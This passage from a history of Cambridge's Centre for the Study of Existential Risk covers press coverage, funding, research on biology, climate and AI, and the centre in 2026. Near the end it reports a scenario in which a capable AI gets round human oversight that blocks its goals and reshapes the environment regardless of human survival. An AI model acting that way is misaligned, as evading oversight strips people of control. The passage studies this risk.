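Brigitte Nerlich's survey of UK newspapers suggests that the launch worked as publicity. Nerlich searched for articles that mentioned both existential risk and artificial intelligence, and found about 200 between 2007 and June 2023. By Nerlich's account, the new centre brought "existential risk" to the media's attention in 2012, and the centre and Rees dominated the discussion for some time afterwards. British readers therefore heard about AI and extinction largely from Rees, the founder who worried about it least. The search would have missed any article that mocked the "Terminator centre" without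 using both phrases, and it didn't measure what readers believed. Wider English-language coverage picked up only from around 2017, probably because of advances in machine learning, as Nerlich suggests.

The headlines do not seem to have put funders off permanently. Price recalled in 2022 that, three years after the founders began planning, the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a large project that included work on how reputation affects science. It is unclear whether the money would have come sooner without the headlines.

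People at the centre became warier of reporters. In a later Less Wrong thread, *Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI and paperclip AI*, a CSER organiser, evidently Ó hÉigeartaigh, said he had sent the newspaper some worst cases with careful qualifications, most of which the article left out. He had also mentioned the paperclip maximiser, a toy example of an AI that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results, and was dismayed that the article presented it as a literal fear. He said FHI had improved its coverage by keeping a list of "safe hands" journalists, and that CSER was considering giving interviews only where it could check the text. Readers in the thread were happier with the article than he was, and one said that the previous two they had seen on the subject were "about 30% Terminator references".

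Price repeatedly discussed the damage that dismissive language can do. In 2022 he proposed that scientists discourage "epistemic slurs" such as "crank" and "pseudoscience". These terms express contempt while seeming to describe, and people who know nothing about a subject can easily pick them up. "Terminator centre" would fit this description, though it isn't among his examples.

Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) began as a paper he wrote with Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director. It mainly criticises an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. Price replied that those who dismiss an extinction risk carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring such a risk does so much more harm than wrongly investigating one. As a crude standard, he used commercial flying, which has about one serious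 accident in ten million flights. He argued that anyone who wants to set AI risk aside should be at least that sure, and he thought *Nature*'s editors could not possibly be.

Price never mentions the Terminator in that paper. The critics he answers said that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms and suited technology companies. That charge is more serious than one of silliness, and it would be hard to trace to a tabloid headline from 2012.

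By 2026 the subject was respectable enough for leading mathematicians to change careers over it. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal that summer, immediately announced a move into AI safety, and set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) repeated Tsimerman's argument that cutting the risk by even 0.1 per cent would save over eight million lives on average. He remained very unsure how large the risk was, but now thought as many people as possible should be looking into it.

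Gowers gave several reasons for having avoided the question of AI risk for years. Climate change had seemed the bigger worry, and the first counterarguments that came to mind had seemed good enough. Gowers had also been afraid of being convinced and then having to do something about it. The reasons did not include ridicule or the Terminator.

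## What the centre has studied since 2013

In January 2013 Price, Rees and Tallinn, who had worldwide press coverage but no money for research, joined FHI in applying to the European Research Council for five years' funding for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta led the bid with Price, Rees and Bostrom, and it got through the first two rounds. They expected to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded. But CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and it thanks a different funder on its project pages, so the bid most likely failed.

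Tallinn's donation kept the centre going in the meantime. It paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time at FHI so that he could manage the work. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted CSER at first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to Cambridge in April 2015, according to *Existential Risk*, a case study the University of Cambridge wrote for the 2021 national assessment of research. CRASSH credits him, as founding executive director, with securing the money and recruiting the team. By January 2025 the centre had 18 full-time staff, ten of them with research titles.

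### The Templeton projects

CSER's main early project was "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", which the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded. Catherine Rhodes managed it from 2016 to 2020, according to World Scientific, and was CSER's executive director from 2019 to 2021. The advisers included Dasgupta and the zoologist Bill Sutherland, who guided the work on biodiversity, and Bostrom, who had written a book on the dangers of AI.

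CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* sets out the hypothesis that people from different disciplines would find new insights and approaches if they studied these risks together in one place. This seems hard to test without a second centre whose specialists work separately. The project team also described a larger hope in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a page on the website of its funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation. They wanted to make humanity much less likely, in the long run, to be destroyed by its own technology.

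The Templeton World Charity Foundation then treated that project as a pilot for another, "A Science of Global Risk", which it put under Rees's direction. CSER divided the new project into three strands: forecasting global risks and modelling the connections between them, working out practical policies, and finding people who would use the results. None of the strands was limited to a particular danger, which suited the centre's general approach.

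### Biology and the environment

Rees's main worry in 2012 was biotechnology. In 2017 CSER researchers asked about 30 experts from Europe and the United States which developments in biological engineering deserved more attention. The group settled on 20 issues, and the researchers presented them that year to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. CSER also brought policymakers and academics together to discuss the treaty, and their main finding was that the science was moving too fast for the bodies that govern it.

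Researchers call this sort of exercise a horizon scan. Governments can use one to decide what to look at, but it doesn't measure how dangerous each issue is, and it will miss anything nobody on the panel has thought of.

The centre's biggest claim to influence in environmental work dates from before it had any researchers. In May 2014 Dasgupta helped to organise a workshop with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and afterwards he encouraged the Pope in person to talk about climate change in his speeches. The workshop led to a Vatican report in April 2015, which partly informed that year's encyclical, *Laudato si'*. The University of Cambridge counts this among CSER's achievements, but universities write these case studies to impress assessors. Most of the credit should probably go to Dasgupta, who chaired CSER but could have spoken to the Pope without it.

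Ó hÉigeartaigh was also worried about the loss of species. He told the Templeton World Charity Foundation about a lecture in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich compared this loss to taking rivets out of an aeroplane. Removing the first few makes no difference, but at some point a wing falls off.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was more cautious in a later survey of the evidence, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). He cited growing scepticism among researchers that biodiversity loss could end humanity, and found that a major review of the harm to human societies had not described a direct path to extinction.

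The most direct work on climate came from Luke Kemp, a research associate at CSER, and his colleagues. In *Climate Endgame* (2022) they argued that researchers had left the worst cases of climate change "dangerously unexplored". They proposed a research programme on how warming might set off other catastrophes and how fragile societies are when it does, and noted that climate change could also make other global threats worse.

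Ó hÉigeartaigh compared this with the views of the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who think the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Both sides could be right, because an outcome can be very unlikely and still deserve more study than it gets, much as Price and Tallinn had argued about AI. In one climate model, for example, low-lying clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and their loss adds another 8 °C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain this is.

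### AI and the Leverhulme Centre

CSER helped to organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in favour of research into safe and beneficial AI. Its best-known report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), came out of a workshop that CSER and FHI held on how people might misuse AI. The report, written by 26 authors from several institutions, covers attacks on computer systems, attacks on physical targets, including drone attacks, and the manipulation of information. It relies largely on expert judgement, because there was little data on attacks that had mostly not happened yet.

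*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that AI researchers take more care over what they publish and consider assessing the risks first. In early 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that was powerful for its time, and the University of Cambridge credits the report with influencing the decision. CSER staff then helped the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and other organisations, to draft norms for publication.

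The report dates from an earlier period of AI. In his Templeton interview, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that AI was not yet capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and that hardly any expert expected AGI in less than 20 years. By 2025 he was writing that a rapidly growing number of research leaders thought AGI feasible in the coming decades "or even years". The report was also about people using AI to do harm, whereas the headlines were about AI that acts on its own, like Skynet.

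Much of Cambridge's work on AI went to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the University of Cambridge (2015) announced in December 2015 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Price, who had argued more publicly than the existential risk centre's other founders that machines might be dangerous, became the new centre's director. Its partners were the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

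The two centres are closely linked. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop the proposal for the Leverhulme Centre while he was running CSER. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) described the result as "a stand-alone centre", yet CSER now lists the launch among its own achievements. The centres also share a programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI, AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* adds that he leads projects on cooperation with researchers in China.

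At the launch he named "autonomous weapons and drones" among the Leverhulme Centre's themes. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* still lists automated warfare under that centre and not under CSER.

### Judging risks without precedent

Because human extinction has never happened, CSER has spent much of its time on how to judge risks with no track record. One of its methods is structured expert elicitation, in which researchers consult experts when there is too little data for a forecast, and organise the questioning to limit the effect of any expert's bias. The answers are still opinions, but probably better ones than a researcher would get by asking informally.

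Another approach is to start from the damage and ask how it could happen. Shahar Avin, one of CSER's first researchers, worked with Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on a classification of global catastrophes (2018). They asked which critical system a catastrophe would break, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. In a nuclear winter, for example, smoke from burning cities spreads through the upper atmosphere and dims the sun, crops fail in countries that took no part in the war, and people starve because they have not prepared other sources of food. A large volcanic eruption could also ruin harvests, so the same precautions might help with both. This overlap is easy to miss in a list of hazards like the ones in the 2012 newspapers, which would put the two under separate headings.

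In 2024 Constantin Arnscheidt and a group including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Kemp and Anders Sandberg went further, arguing that early research on global catastrophes had concentrated too much on hazards and neglected what makes societies vulnerable and what amplifies shocks. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues also stressed that extreme risks are systemic when they advised Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*.

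Adrian Currie, a philosopher at the centre from 2016 to 2018, studied the researchers themselves. He argued that studying existential risk requires a particular kind of creativity, which the incentives in most traditional sciences are badly suited to producing. Price and Rees had made a similar point about reputation when they planned the centre.

When the Templeton interviewer asked about Hollywood's version of AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that a film needs a protagonist and a story arc, which real events may lack. In his view, people who concentrate on a Terminator scenario consider only a small part of what could happen, and perhaps not the most realistic part.

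### How much of the work concerned AI

AI is one of CSER's four research areas, along with biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The university's case study for the 2021 assessment allows a rough count of the work in each area. It lists six publications that represent the centre's research and describes seven pieces of international policy work. The table sorts all 13 by main subject, counting each meeting, report or set of negotiations once. It leaves out the centre's work with the British parliament and the follow-up to the report on malicious use.

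| Main subject | Publications | Policy work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Climate and environment | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Existential risk in general, including methods | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Biology | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Duties to future generations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Military deterrence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **6** | **7** | **13** |

Three of the 13 are about AI: the report on malicious use, advice to the European Commission on its AI policy, and a contribution to United Nations negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Only the UN contribution is mainly about anything like a Terminator, although drones also appear in the malicious use report.

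Thirteen items is a small sample, and the university chose them to show its philosophers at their best. This probably explains why the sample includes no biology publications, since biologists' papers would normally go into another department's submission. All three workshop topics that CSER names on its website are biological. The university had no obvious reason to leave AI out, because it gave AI its own section in the case study. A count covering all of Cambridge would give AI a much higher share, because it would include the Leverhulme Centre.

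### The centre in 2026

CSER is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. Of the three, only CSER isn't mainly about AI. The others are the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark helped to start, paid for a five-year director's post at the centre, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge*. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023, and S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. In 2012, io9 had named five of the centre's advisers, including Tegmark. None of the five was on the advisory board by January 2025, but Rees and Tallinn still were.

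Amadae works on nuclear war, climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She and Avin had earlier written a chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It is probably the closest that anyone at CSER has come to studying the Skynet scenario, in which an AI controls nuclear weapons. In May 2026 she helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons.

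In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), Amadae described some of the centre's current projects. One researcher has developed a bond index to help large investors see where their money goes, so that they can avoid, for example, fossil fuels or AI. Others have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. The centre has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders, meant to show them how easily their decisions could make conflict more likely. Amadae was struck by how little persuasion the leaders needed to buy more kinds of weapons.

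CSER has also begun to teach, launching a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries. The centre plans to admit its first PhD students in the autumn of 2027. SJ Beard, who has been at the centre since 2016, has co-edited two collections that could serve as textbooks, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

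Rees's fears have hardly changed since the Sunday Times reported them in 2012. He later told Physics Today that his worst nightmare was an engineered pandemic or the collapse of the networks that carry electricity and the internet.

### AI against other causes of extinction

In a 2025 review, Ó hÉigeartaigh examined what could kill everyone and how likely that is. This is a narrower question than CSER usually asks, since a disaster can ruin civilisation and leave survivors, and many of the centre's subjects are unlikely to cause extinction on their own. One estimate, based on how long humans and their relatives have survived, puts the chance of extinction from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts below one in 870,000 per year. Ó hÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Another estimate is that a nuclear war between Russia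 and the United States would kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, but he thinks even that would be unlikely to kill everyone directly.

He is less sure about engineered organisms. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not stop them.

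AI could make wars worse or speed up other dangerous technologies, but Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the scenario most directly linked to extinction to be one in which people build AGI and lose control of it. A capable system whose goals differ slightly from ours might get round human oversight because it interferes with those goals. It might then alter the environment on a large scale without regard for whether people survive. The danger from such changes to the environment is Price and Tallinn's gorilla argument from 2012, while the resistance to oversight is closer to Skynet's motive in the films.

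Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a one in ten chance of AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. He adds that many leading researchers think such outcomes highly unlikely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI accounting for more than half of that risk, at one in ten. Ó hÉigeartaigh says it is reasonable to regard such figures as partly guesswork. The survey has the same weakness, because AI researchers have no past human extinction on which to base their estimates.

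He gives no odds of his own and does not rank the dangers outright, but he suggests that technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk of extinction. No newspaper included those in its list of dangers in 2012.
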